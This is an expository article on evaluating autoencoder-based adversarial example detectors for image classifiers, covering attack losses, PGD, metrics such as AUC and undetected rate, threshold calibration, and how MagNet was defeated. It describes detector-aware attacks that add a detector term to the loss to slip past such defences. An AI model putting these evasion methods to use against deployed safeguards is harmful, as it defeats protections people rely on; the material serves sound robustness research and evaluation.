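# Evaluating reconstruction-based adversarial example detectors against attacks with different loss functions

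## How a reconstruction-based detector works and what an attack loss is

A reconstruction-based detector is meant to catch adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that an image classifier gets them wrong. The detector passes each incoming image through a separate model that has learned to rebuild ordinary images, and flags the image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Researchers test such a detector by attacking the classifier and counting how many of the resulting images the detector flags. The attack creates these images by optimising a function called the attack loss. Two attacks with the same limit but different losses can produce quite different images, so a detector's measured success depends partly on the choice of loss.

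### Classifiers and perturbations

A neural network classifier takes an image x, which is an array of pixel values, and computes one number for each class. These numbers are the logits, written Z(x). A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. Softmax preserves order, so it is also the one with the largest logit.

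An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the output is a particular wrong class t. Untargeted attacks are easier because more labels count as a success.

The perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of δ in some norm. If δ changes three pixel values by 3, −4 and 0, its L1 norm is 7, the sum of the absolute changes. Its L2 norm is 5, the Euclidean length, and its L∞ norm is 4, the largest absolute change. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255 in L∞, so no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. These norms are used to approximate what a person would notice, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

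### Detection, step by step

The reconstruction model is usually an autoencoder. Its encoder maps the image to a hidden representation, generally a smaller one, and its decoder maps that representation back to an image. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes the method that many later detectors follow.

The defender first trains the autoencoder on clean images only, adjusting it to minimise the mean squared difference between each image and its rebuilt version r(x). For any new image the defender then computes the reconstruction error:

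E(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖

A high-order norm of the reconstruction error depends mostly on the pixel with the largest error, while a low-order norm depends on errors across the whole image. Meng and Chen found it enough to run one detector with L1 and another with L2.

To set the threshold τ, the defender computes the error on clean images that weren't used in training and picks a value that only a small share of them exceed. That share is the false positive rate (FPR). A lower threshold catches smaller perturbations but also rejects more clean images. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) gives an exact rule for choosing it. With n held-out clean scores and a desired FPR of α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. For 999 images and a 5% rate, that is the 950th smallest score. The rule controls the FPR, on average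 over calibration sets, as long as future clean images resemble the calibration images. It fails if the camera, the preprocessing or the mix of subjects changes. In the paper's own test, with 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing, a desired FPR of 5% gave a measured FPR of 5.58%.

At test time the detector flags any image whose error exceeds τ. The procedure needs no adversarial examples, so the detector is unsupervised. Meng and Chen wanted this because a detector trained on examples from one attack may not recognise those from another.

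Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers often picture that part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. An autoencoder trained only on natural images should reconstruct points on the surface well and points off it badly. Reconstruction-based detectors assume that attacks push images off the surface, which should raise the reconstruction error.

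One problem is that this assumption may be false. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) cites work arguing that adversarial examples can exist inside the distribution of natural data, so a model of that distribution might not be enough to detect them.

The other problem is that a small perturbation may barely change the reconstruction error, even if the assumption holds. If the autoencoder removes the perturbation completely, so that r(x + δ) = r(x), the error can grow by at most the length of δ. If it instead copies the perturbation, so that r(x + δ) = r(x) + δ, the error does not change. For example, if a clean image has an L2 error of 3 and the autoencoder removes a perturbation of length 1 that is perpendicular to x − r(x), the new error is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. The errors of clean images can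 easily differ from one another by more than this 5% rise. A small perturbation changes the error a lot only if it changes the autoencoder's output by much more than it changes the input.

Detection can fall sharply as the perturbation shrinks. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that MagNet detects 100% of the images from a simple one-step attack at ε = 32 (presumably out of 255) and 3% at ε = 16. Meng and Chen knew of this weakness and added a second kind of detector, which compares the classifier's outputs on the image and on its reconstruction.

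### What a detector can reconstruct

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) rebuilds the image from the class that the classifier predicted. It uses a capsule network, which has a group of neurons for each class. Each group's output describes how its class appears in the image, such as its position or slant. The detector sets every group except the predicted class's to zero and rebuilds the image from what remains. If an attack has made the classifier label a 6 as a 1, the rebuilt image tends to look like a 1, and its distance from the input is large. This design relies on a mismatch between the image and the predicted class, so it can work even if the attack stays on the natural-image manifold. However, it measures that mismatch by pixel distance, which Frosst and colleagues concede tracks meaning poorly on more complex colour images.

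A detector can also work inside the classifier. Yun and colleagues take the output of the classifier's last hidden layer and train small networks to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from it. On clean images, the outputs of different layers are related in consistent ways. They hypothesize that an adversarial perturbation often grows abruptly at a few consecutive layers and disrupts those relationships there. They compared clean images with altered copies across 12 pairings of dataset and classifier. At least one layer-to-layer jump exceeded its normal range in 87.5% of attacked images, against 3.6% of images with harmless changes such as crops, flips and noise. This supports the hypothesis reasonably well, but the attacks targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who knows about the layer check has a reason to avoid such jumps.

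### How PGD searches for a perturbation

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find a perturbation within a fixed budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a maximisation problem: among all allowed perturbations, find the one that makes the loss L largest. Under an L∞ budget, each step is

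xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the true class, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only "up" or "down", α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. For L∞, the projection is clipping. If a pixel starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 3, three upward steps would take it to 109, and the projection puts it back at 108. A further clip keeps every pixel within the valid range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, amounts to a single step of size ε.

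The loss surface has many peaks, so testers usually start the search at a random point inside the budget and often repeat it from several others. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. The result is good evidence that PGD maximises cross-entropy well on an undefended classifier, but the images PGD finds may not be the hardest for a detector, because the loss did not include the detector.

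### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, and attackers reuse it with the goal reversed. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class:

CE = −log p_y

An untargeted attack maximises it. A targeted attack instead minimises −log pₜ for the class it wants.

Carlini and Wagner proposed the margin loss, which works directly on logits. In its untargeted form the attack minimises

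f(x′) = max( Z_y − max Zᵢ , −κ ), where the inner maximum runs over the wrong classes i ≠ y.

The difference inside the loss is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The confidence parameter κ sets how far a wrong class's logit must exceed the true class's before the loss becomes constant and the attack stops widening the gap. With κ = 0, this happens as soon as the two logits are equal. The targeted form replaces the difference with the largest logit among the non-target classes minus the target's logit.

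The table uses invented logits from a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and ship. It gives both losses for a clean photograph of a cat and for two attacked versions of it.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | Margin loss, κ = 0 | Margin loss, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrowly misclassified | 2, 2.5, 0 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 0 | −0.5 |
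| Confidently misclassified | 0, 5, 0 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0 | −2 |

For the clean photograph, the exponentials of the logits are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probability of cat is 20.1/28.5, or 0.71, and the cross-entropy, its negative logarithm, is 0.35. The margin is 3 − 2 = 1. The two losses behave differently once the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy rises from 1.02 for the less confident misclassified version to 5.01 for the confident one, so an attack that maximises it can still increase the loss by continuing to the confident version. The margin loss with κ = 0 is zero for both. With κ = 2, the confident version scores better, but a lead larger than 2 would not improve the score further.

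Cross-entropy and the margin loss also differ in how they treat classes other than the nearest rival. Raising the ship logit of the clean photograph from 0 to 1.9 increases cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.53, which looks like progress for the attack. The margin loss does not change, because dog is still the nearest rival and cat still leads it by exactly 1.

Small differences in the loss formula can determine whether an attack works. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, looking for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong class. For the hardest target class, the margin computed on logits always succeeded, while the same margin computed on softmax probabilities succeeded 18% to 53% of the time, depending on how they kept the pixels in range. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but for a randomly chosen target it needed perturbations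 roughly 20% to 27% larger than the logit margin did. Later losses include the DLR loss, which rescales the margin, and losses based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Gini impurity and the Fisher–Rao distance.

### The parts of an attack objective

Papers often describe an attack by a single name, but its objective can contain up to three parts, and each can vary separately. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, write all of them out:

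minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

The squared distance penalizes the size of the perturbation. The classification term ℓ_c is a margin loss. The detector term ℓ_d is the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its threshold, or zero if the image passes the detector. The weights c and d balance the terms, and the attack searches for good values of both.

PGD limits the perturbation to a hard budget ε but does not penalise larger perturbations within it. An attack that minimises distance tends to stop just past the decision boundary with a small perturbation, while PGD on cross-entropy tends to use much of the budget. If a reconstruction-based detector catches one attack and misses the other, the cause may be the size of the perturbation rather than the classification term.

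With a fixed budget, the general combined objective is

minimise L_cls(x + δ) + λ · s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L_cls is any classification term that is low when the attack succeeds (the margin loss, say, or cross-entropy with a minus sign), s is the detector's score, and λ is the weight on evading the detector. For a reconstruction-based detector, s is usually the reconstruction error. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, treat this weighted sum as the traditional way to attack a detector, and note that a suitable λ is hard to find.

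The cat photograph shows why, and also why the choice of λ depends on the classification term. If the detector's threshold is 3 and the reconstruction error is 2.5 for the clean version, 2.8 for the narrowly misclassified version and 4.0 for the confidently misclassified version, only the narrow version both fools the classifier and passes the detector. With the margin loss at κ = 0, the narrow version has the lowest combined objective for every λ between 0 and about 3.3. At κ = 2, the range is 1.25 to 5. With cross-entropy, no value of λ gives it the lowest objective. The confident version, which the detector flags, has the lowest objective when λ is below about 3.1, and the clean version, which the classifier gets right, has the lowest above that. A tester who tried only cross-entropy would see the attack fail at every λ and might attribute the failure to the detector. Real attacks rarely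 fail this completely, because they pass through many intermediate images and can save any of them.

Setting λ to zero gives a detector-unaware attack, which targets only the classifier. A detector-aware attack also includes in its loss the score of the detector, or of a local copy that the attacker has trained. Papers use different names for these attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish zero-knowledge attackers, who do not know that a detector exists; perfect-knowledge attackers, who have its parameters; and limited-knowledge attackers, who know how the defender trained it but must build their own copy. Yun and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who is unaware of the detector, which Carlini and Wagner would call zero knowledge.

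A detector can perform far worse when the attack loss takes it into account. One of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's survey was a separate network trained to tell clean digits from attacked ones. It identified detector-unaware attacks with 98% accuracy. When Carlini and Wagner included the detector's output in the attack loss, the attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than an undefended classifier required. That detector learned from adversarial examples and did not reconstruct its inputs, so these figures do not apply directly to reconstruction-based detectors. However, attacks of this sort defeated all ten detectors, and Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious choice of loss often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

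## How detection rate and AUC are computed, and what they leave out

Most papers compare a detector's scores on clean images with its scores on attacked ones and summarize the comparison as a detection rate or an AUC. Neither number measures how often the attack fooled the classifier. This matters when the attack loss varies, because a new loss can change both the number of successful attacks and the share of them that the detector flags.

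### From scores to a curve

With s(x) for the score and τ for the threshold, the two basic rates are

FPR(τ) = (clean images with s(x) > τ) / (all clean images)

detection rate(τ) = (adversarial examples with s(x) > τ) / (all adversarial examples)

Lowering the threshold can only raise these rates or leave them unchanged. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. The AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean image, with ties counting half:

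AUC = P(s_adv > s_clean) + ½ P(s_adv = s_clean)

If three clean images score 1, 2 and 4 and two adversarial examples score 3 and 5, there are six pairs of one clean image and one adversarial example. The adversarial example scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) prefers AUC to accuracy because accuracy depends on the threshold, and the best threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms. That makes AUC a reasonable first comparison of two scores. But a detector in use has a single threshold, and half of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers FPRs above 50%, where the detector would reject most clean images.

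FPR95 describes one point on the curve, the FPR at the highest threshold where the detector still catches at least 95% of the adversarial examples. Some papers use another level, such as 90% in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023). A tester needs adversarial examples to find this threshold, and it differs for each attack loss. A defender running an unsupervised detector has to set one threshold on clean images before any attack arrives, so the detection rate at a fixed FPR better reflects that situation.

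An AUC of 0.5 means the scores rank attacked and clean images no better than chance. Below 0.5, adversarial examples tend to score lower than clean images, and at 0, every adversarial example scores lower than every clean image. For a reconstruction-based detector, this would mean the autoencoder rebuilds attacked images more accurately than clean ones. It can happen when the attack loss includes the detector's score and the attack keeps lowering that score further than it needs to evade detection. Bryniarski and colleagues pushed four detectors below 0.5 this way. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured AUCs between 0.00 and 0.05 for seven detectors of AI-generated images. They perturbed both the real and the generated images, which makes a full reversal easier because the attack moves both sets of scores.

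A defender could also flag unusually low scores, but an attacker who expected this could aim for an ordinary score. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 can still catch some adversarial examples. If 40% of them score above every clean image and 60% score below every one, the AUC is 0.4, but the detector can catch that 40% with no false alarms.

### Two detectors with the same AUC

Suppose 90% of adversarial examples score above every clean image on detector A, and the other 10% score below every clean image. A random adversarial example then scores higher than a random clean image 90% of the time, so the AUC is 0.90. On detector B, every adversarial example scores above 90% of the clean images and below the other 10%, so the AUC is also 0.90.

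| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detection rate at 5% FPR | 90% | 0% |
| FPR95 | 100% | 10% |

At 5% FPR, the threshold lies among the scores of the highest-scoring 10% of clean images. Detector A catches 90% of adversarial examples at that threshold, while detector B catches none. To catch 95%, detector A's threshold must drop below every clean image's score, because the adversarial examples it missed score lower than all the clean images. Detector B's threshold only has to drop below the scores of the top 10%. Detector A is the better choice for a defender who can tolerate few false alarms, and detector B is better for one who must catch nearly everything and can accept rejecting a tenth of clean images.

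Yun and colleagues report a milder case of the same contrast. They test one detector on small colour photographs against FGSM, the single-step method, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

| Detection rate at an FPR of | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.8% | 94.1% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| AutoAttack | 88.9% | 89.9% | 91.9% | 93.9% |

AutoAttack looks easier to detect than FGSM at 5% FPR but harder by every other metric in the table. Its FPR95 is above 50%, compared with between 10% and 25% for FGSM.

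These rates also put an upper bound on the AUC. The detection rate for AutoAttack is at most 93.9% at FPRs up to 50%, so the four points allow an AUC of at most about 0.96. The main comparison by Yun and colleagues gives 0.9999 for AutoAttack on the same dataset and type of classifier, at what appears to be the same budget. The two results cannot come from the same set of scores, so either the runs or settings differed or one of the results is wrong. Readers can make this check on any paper that gives both an AUC and a few detection rates.

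One remedy is to compute the area under only the part of the curve that a defender would use. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) integrates the detection rate over FPRs from 0 to 0.1% and divides by 0.1%, so a perfect detector scores 1. With a range of 0 to 5%, detector A would score 0.9 and detector B 0.

### Counting the attacks that get through

A detection rate covers only the attacks that fooled the classifier. Suppose a tester uses two loss functions to attack the same 1,000 images, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly.

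| | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fool the classifier | 600 | 950 |
| Fool the classifier, and the detector flags them | 480 | 760 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
| Fool the classifier and pass the detector | 120 | 190 |
| Undetected rate | 12% | 19% |
| System robust accuracy | 88% | 81% |

By detection rate, the losses are equally dangerous. But the second gets 190 wrong answers past the whole system and the first gets 120. The last two rows of the table use these formulas:

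undetected rate = (attacked inputs that fool the classifier and have s(x′) ≤ τ) / (all attacked inputs)

system robust accuracy = 1 − undetected rate

The undetected rate is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector misses. This gives 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 for loss 1 and 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 for loss 2.

System robust accuracy should cover only images that the classifier got right before the attack. The classifier in Yun and colleagues' experiments has a clean accuracy of 92.5%, so it gets about 75 of every 1,000 images wrong without any attack. Including those images would count some ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

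The term "undetected rate" comes from Qin and colleagues' paper on capsule reconstructions. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, had already proposed nearly the same measure, the joint success rate. They objected that a standard ROC curve does not account for a system's ability to resist an attack. They plot a modified curve that uses the joint success rate, and summarise it by the value at which that rate equals the FPR. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (2020) drops AUC for a similar reason, arguing that it does not suit a worst-case evaluation.

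A weakness of the undetected rate is that it combines the classifier's robustness with the detector's. An undetected rate of 12% could mean that the attack fooled the classifier on 120 of 1,000 images and the detector flagged none of them, or that it fooled the classifier on all 1,000 and the detector flagged 880. A paper therefore needs to report the attack's success rate as well. Bryniarski and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in their own metric, the share of targeted attacks that succeed at a given FPR. These formulas also treat each loss separately, whereas *MEAD* (2022) counts an image as detected only if the detector flags every successful attack on it.

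### Failed attacks and the choice of images

Papers don't always say what they did with the attacks that failed. In the example above, loss 1 failed on 400 images. If the detector flagged 100 of those as well, a tester could calculate three different percentages:

- 480 of 600, or 80%, by counting only successful attacks;
- 580 of 1,000, or 58%, by counting every attacked image that the detector flagged;
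- 880 of 1,000, or 88%, by treating every failed attack as a detection.

The 88% is a valid system robust accuracy but misleading as a detection rate. If an attack with a weak loss fooled the classifier on only 10 of 1,000 images and the detector missed all 10, the same calculation would give 99%. Weak attacks are common enough for this to matter. On 100 handwritten digits, *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports success rates of 46% for FGSM, 91% for a repeated version of it, and 100% for an attack by Carlini and Wagner under the same norm.

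A detection rate computed over all attacked images can overstate or understate how well a detector catches successful attacks, and Yun and colleagues' results show both. They combined their detector with classifiers trained on attacked images to resist more attacks. For the most robust classifier, 55.9% of attacks failed, the detector flagged 73.0% of all attacked images, and the system robust accuracy was 83.1%. Successful attacks that the detector caught therefore made up 27.2% of all attacked images. Since the attack fooled the classifier on 44.1% of images, the detection rate on successful attacks was 27.2/44.1, or about 62%. The same arithmetic gives 82% on failed attacks, so the overall 73% overstates how well the detector caught successful ones. For the least robust classifier, the overall rate was 72% and the rate on successful attacks was 76%, so the overall rate understates detection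 of successful attacks.

Qin and colleagues argue that a detector does not have to catch failed attacks, since the classifier still gives the right answer. But a failed attack is not a normal clean image either, so adding it to the clean set would distort the FPR. The cleanest solution is to score failed attacks separately. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) do this in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, for detectors that look for signs of attack in records of AI agents' actions.

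Keeping only successful attacks can also distort the AUC, because some images are easier to attack than others. Suppose half of the clean photographs show textured scenes with a reconstruction error of 4, half show smooth scenes with an error of 2, and the perturbation changes neither error. If attacks using one loss fool the classifier on 90% of the textured images and 30% of the smooth ones, three quarters of the successful attacks are on textured images. Comparing them with the full clean set gives an AUC of 0.625, even though the detector does not respond to the perturbation. A stronger loss that fools the classifier on every image gives an AUC of 0.5. The weaker loss looks easier to detect only because its successful attacks are mostly on images that already had high errors.

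A tester can remove this effect by comparing each successful attack with the clean version of the same image. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) uses this pairing and reports AUCs above 0.997. In the textured and smooth example, pairing would give the correct AUC of 0.5 for both losses. Pairing is good for measuring the perturbation's effect on the score, but the FPR should come from the full clean set, because the paired clean images are mostly textured and don't represent the images the detector will receive in use. To compare two losses directly, a tester can also use only the images on which attacks with both losses succeeded, and report the undetected rate over all images as well.

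A comparison of detectors rather than losses should test every detector on the same attacked images. Wan and Yang do this with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. From 5,000 photographs, they keep those that CLIP labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, which leaves 3,066 for their main PGD attack. They also use one threshold per detector for all attacks.

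Their results show that the loss can matter a lot even with this care. They ran an automatic version of PGD with two losses at the same budget. A detector called TTP, which relies on padding the image, caught 99.8% of the successful cross-entropy attacks and 59.1% of the successful attacks that used the DLR loss. Another detector, Defend-CLIP, caught 0.1% of the successful cross-entropy attacks and 53.9% of the successful DLR attacks. These detectors do not reconstruct images, and the attacks were not designed to evade them, so the figures are weak evidence of how reconstruction-based detectors would do. But they do show that a tester cannot assume one loss is the hardest for every detector.

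### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to come from clean images not used to fit the detector, because reconstruction errors tend to be lower on training images than on new ones. If 95% of training images have an error below 2 but only 88% of new ones do, a threshold of 2 gives an FPR of 12% on new images instead of the intended 5%.

Yun and colleagues use separate images for each step. Besides the calibration and test images already mentioned, they use 40,000 clean images to fit the detector's networks and 5,000 more to put its two component scores on a common scale. Their measured FPR is 5.58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.98% to 6.25%, which barely includes the intended 5%.

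Small calibration sets make the threshold unreliable. Yun and colleagues found that with 100 calibration images, the measured FPR averaged 5.25% across repeated samples, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and exceeded about 8.3% in one sample in twenty. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.59 points. A larger set does not help if future images are of a different kind. The threshold set on ordinary images flagged 79% of harmless pixelated images and 35% of images with random noise. Resetting it on clean images of each kind brought both rates back to about 5%.

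The calibration rule of Yun and colleagues controls the FPR on average, so any particular calibration set may still give a threshold that is too low. Wan and Yang use a stricter rule. With n clean scores sorted from smallest to largest, they set the threshold at the smallest rank k for which

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) (1 − α)ⁱ αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

Here α is the desired FPR and δ is the accepted chance that the true FPR exceeds it. They chose α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, with 50,000 calibration images. The rule leaves 38 of those images above the threshold, whereas taking the top 0.1% would leave 50. The higher threshold detects fewer adversarial examples, but it limits the chance of exceeding the desired FPR to 5%. This guarantee holds only if the calibration images are independent draws from the images that the detector will face.

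Measuring a low FPR also takes many test images, because false alarms are rare. VoteAlign, the detector that Wan and Yang propose, flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images, which gives an observed FPR of 0.027% and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.037%. It raised no false alarms on two smaller datasets of 2,000 clean images each. With zero events in n trials, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n, so the true FPR on each of these datasets could still be as high as 0.15%. Wan and Yang acknowledge that earlier reports had used the same evaluation images. If those earlier results influenced the design, the bound is somewhat too optimistic.

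### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain similar numbers of clean and attacked images, but a working system may see very few attacks. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on the share of inputs that are attacks, π:

precision = π · (detection rate) / (π · (detection rate) + (1 − π) · FPR)

Detector A catches 90% of adversarial examples at 5% FPR. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 100,000 images, the detector then flags 90 of the 100 adversarial examples and 5% of the 99,900 clean images, which is 4,995. Fewer than 2% of the flagged images are adversarial, so a person checking them would look at about 55 clean images for every adversarial example found.

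The AUC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on π. One of Abbasi and colleagues' agent detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but they measured 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the problem in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and reports that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had FPRs of around 1%.

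The frequency of attacks also affects which threshold is best. Yun and colleagues calculate the accuracy of the whole system as

(1 − p) · (clean accuracy) + p · (robust accuracy)

where p is the probability that an input is an attack, and a clean image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector lets it through. Under FGSM, moving from 1% to 5% FPR raised robust accuracy from 71.4% to 91.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 88.5%. By this formula, the stricter 5% setting is better only if attacks make up more than about 14% of inputs. The formula gives every error the same weight, so a defender who fears one missed attack more than several rejected photographs would switch sooner. The defender also has to guess p, which the attacker can change at will.

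## 2017 to 2018: MagNet and the attack losses that defeated it

In its original tests, MagNet stopped almost every attack on images of handwritten digits. Within about a year, researchers had defeated it in two ways. One attack included the whole defence in its loss, while the other changed only how the loss penalised the size of the perturbation and took no account of MagNet. MagNet is still used as a baseline for new detectors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with MagNet, although it says that detector-aware attacks routinely bypass detectors of this kind.

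### How MagNet works

MagNet adds detectors and a reformer, all based on autoencoders, to an existing classifier without retraining it. It rejects an incoming image if any detector flags it. Otherwise, the reformer reconstructs the image, and the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original. Meng and Chen expected the detectors to catch images far from the natural-image manifold. Images close to the manifold might pass, but they expected the reformer to move these back onto it, where the classifier is more reliable.

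Some of the detectors use reconstruction error, as described earlier. The others compare the classifier's probabilities on the image, p, with its probabilities on the reconstruction, q. The two should be similar for a clean image. For an attacked image they may differ a lot even if the image and its reconstruction look alike, because the reconstruction can lose the small changes that fooled the classifier. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

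JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q) and KL(p ‖ m) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they move apart.

If one logit is far above the others, softmax gives a probability close to 1 for both the image and the reconstruction, and the divergence between them is close to 0. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a temperature T > 1 before applying softmax. Suppose there are two classes, and the leading logit is ahead by 15 on the image and by 5 on the reconstruction. At T = 1, the leading probabilities are above 0.999 and 0.993, and the divergence is about 0.002. At T = 10, they are 0.82 and 0.62, and the divergence is about 0.024. In their tests, low temperatures worked better against attacks with a low confidence parameter κ, and high temperatures against those with a high κ.

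On MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, MagNet used two reconstruction-error detectors and no divergence detectors. Each threshold allowed at most 0.1% of clean validation images to exceed it. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean test images from 99.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, it used one reconstruction-error detector with a false positive rate limit of 0.5%, and divergence detectors at T = 10 and T = 40 with a limit of 1%. Clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

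MagNet's autoencoders were tiny, with three filters in each hidden layer. The CIFAR-10 version did not downsample the image, so each hidden layer had as many values as the image. A network like this can learn to copy its input, including any adversarial perturbation. Meng and Chen trained theirs to remove added noise, which discourages copying but may not prevent it.

### The threat model and the random choice of autoencoder

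Meng and Chen consider three kinds of attacker, all of whom know the classifier. The "blackbox" attacker does not know the defence's parameters, and in their tests this attacker ignored MagNet entirely. The "graybox" attacker knows the defence's architecture, its training data and everything else about it except its parameters. The "whitebox" attacker knows the parameters too. Meng and Chen do not claim security against whitebox attacks, and when they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack directly against the reformer, every resulting image fooled it.

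For the graybox case, they borrowed an idea from cryptography. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or image, much like a secret key. To make the autoencoders differ, the defender trains n of them together to minimise

Σᵢ MSE(x, rᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(rᵢ(x), r̄(x))

Here MSE is the mean squared error, rᵢ(x) is the reconstruction by autoencoder i, and r̄(x) is the average of all n reconstructions. The first sum favours accurate reconstructions, and the second, weighted by α, favours reconstructions that differ from the average.

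The MagNet paper tested random selection of the reformer on CIFAR-10, using eight autoencoders and α = 0.2. Each attack targeted one autoencoder. When MagNet used that autoencoder as its reformer, the classifier labelled almost none of the attacked images correctly. When it used a different one, accuracy was 90% to 94%. With a random pick, accuracy was about 81%. That figure follows almost entirely from the odds, since the attacker targets the wrong autoencoder seven times in eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%.

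This is weak evidence of security against a graybox attacker. Meng and Chen removed the detectors for this test because the Carlini–Wagner attack could handle only one network. They used only κ = 0, and they never tried attacking several autoencoders at once, although they had said an attacker would need to do this.

### What the original results count

Meng and Chen count an attacked image as defended if a detector flags it or the classifier correctly labels the reformed version. This is close to system robust accuracy, except that the classifier is run on the reformed image. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks.

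| Attack | MNIST, classifier alone | MNIST, with MagNet | CIFAR-10, classifier alone | CIFAR-10, with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, smaller ε | 96.8% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, larger ε | 91.1% | 100.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative L∞, smaller ε | 95.2% | 100.0% | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative L∞, larger ε | 72.0% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative L2, smaller ε | 86.7% | 99.2% | 18.4% | 76.3% |
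| Iterative L2, larger ε | 76.6% | 100.0% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

The iterative attacks repeat FGSM in smaller steps. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps across it until the label changes. The L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible.

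Six of the ten MNIST attacks were too weak to test MagNet well. The undefended classifier still labelled at least 72% of the images correctly under each of the six, and 96.8% under the weakest. The FGSM attacks used perturbation budgets (ε) of 0.005 and 0.010 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about one and three steps out of 255. *Defense-GAN*, a 2018 paper on a rival defence, used ε = 0.3 for its FGSM test on MNIST and reported lower accuracy for MagNet than for its own method.

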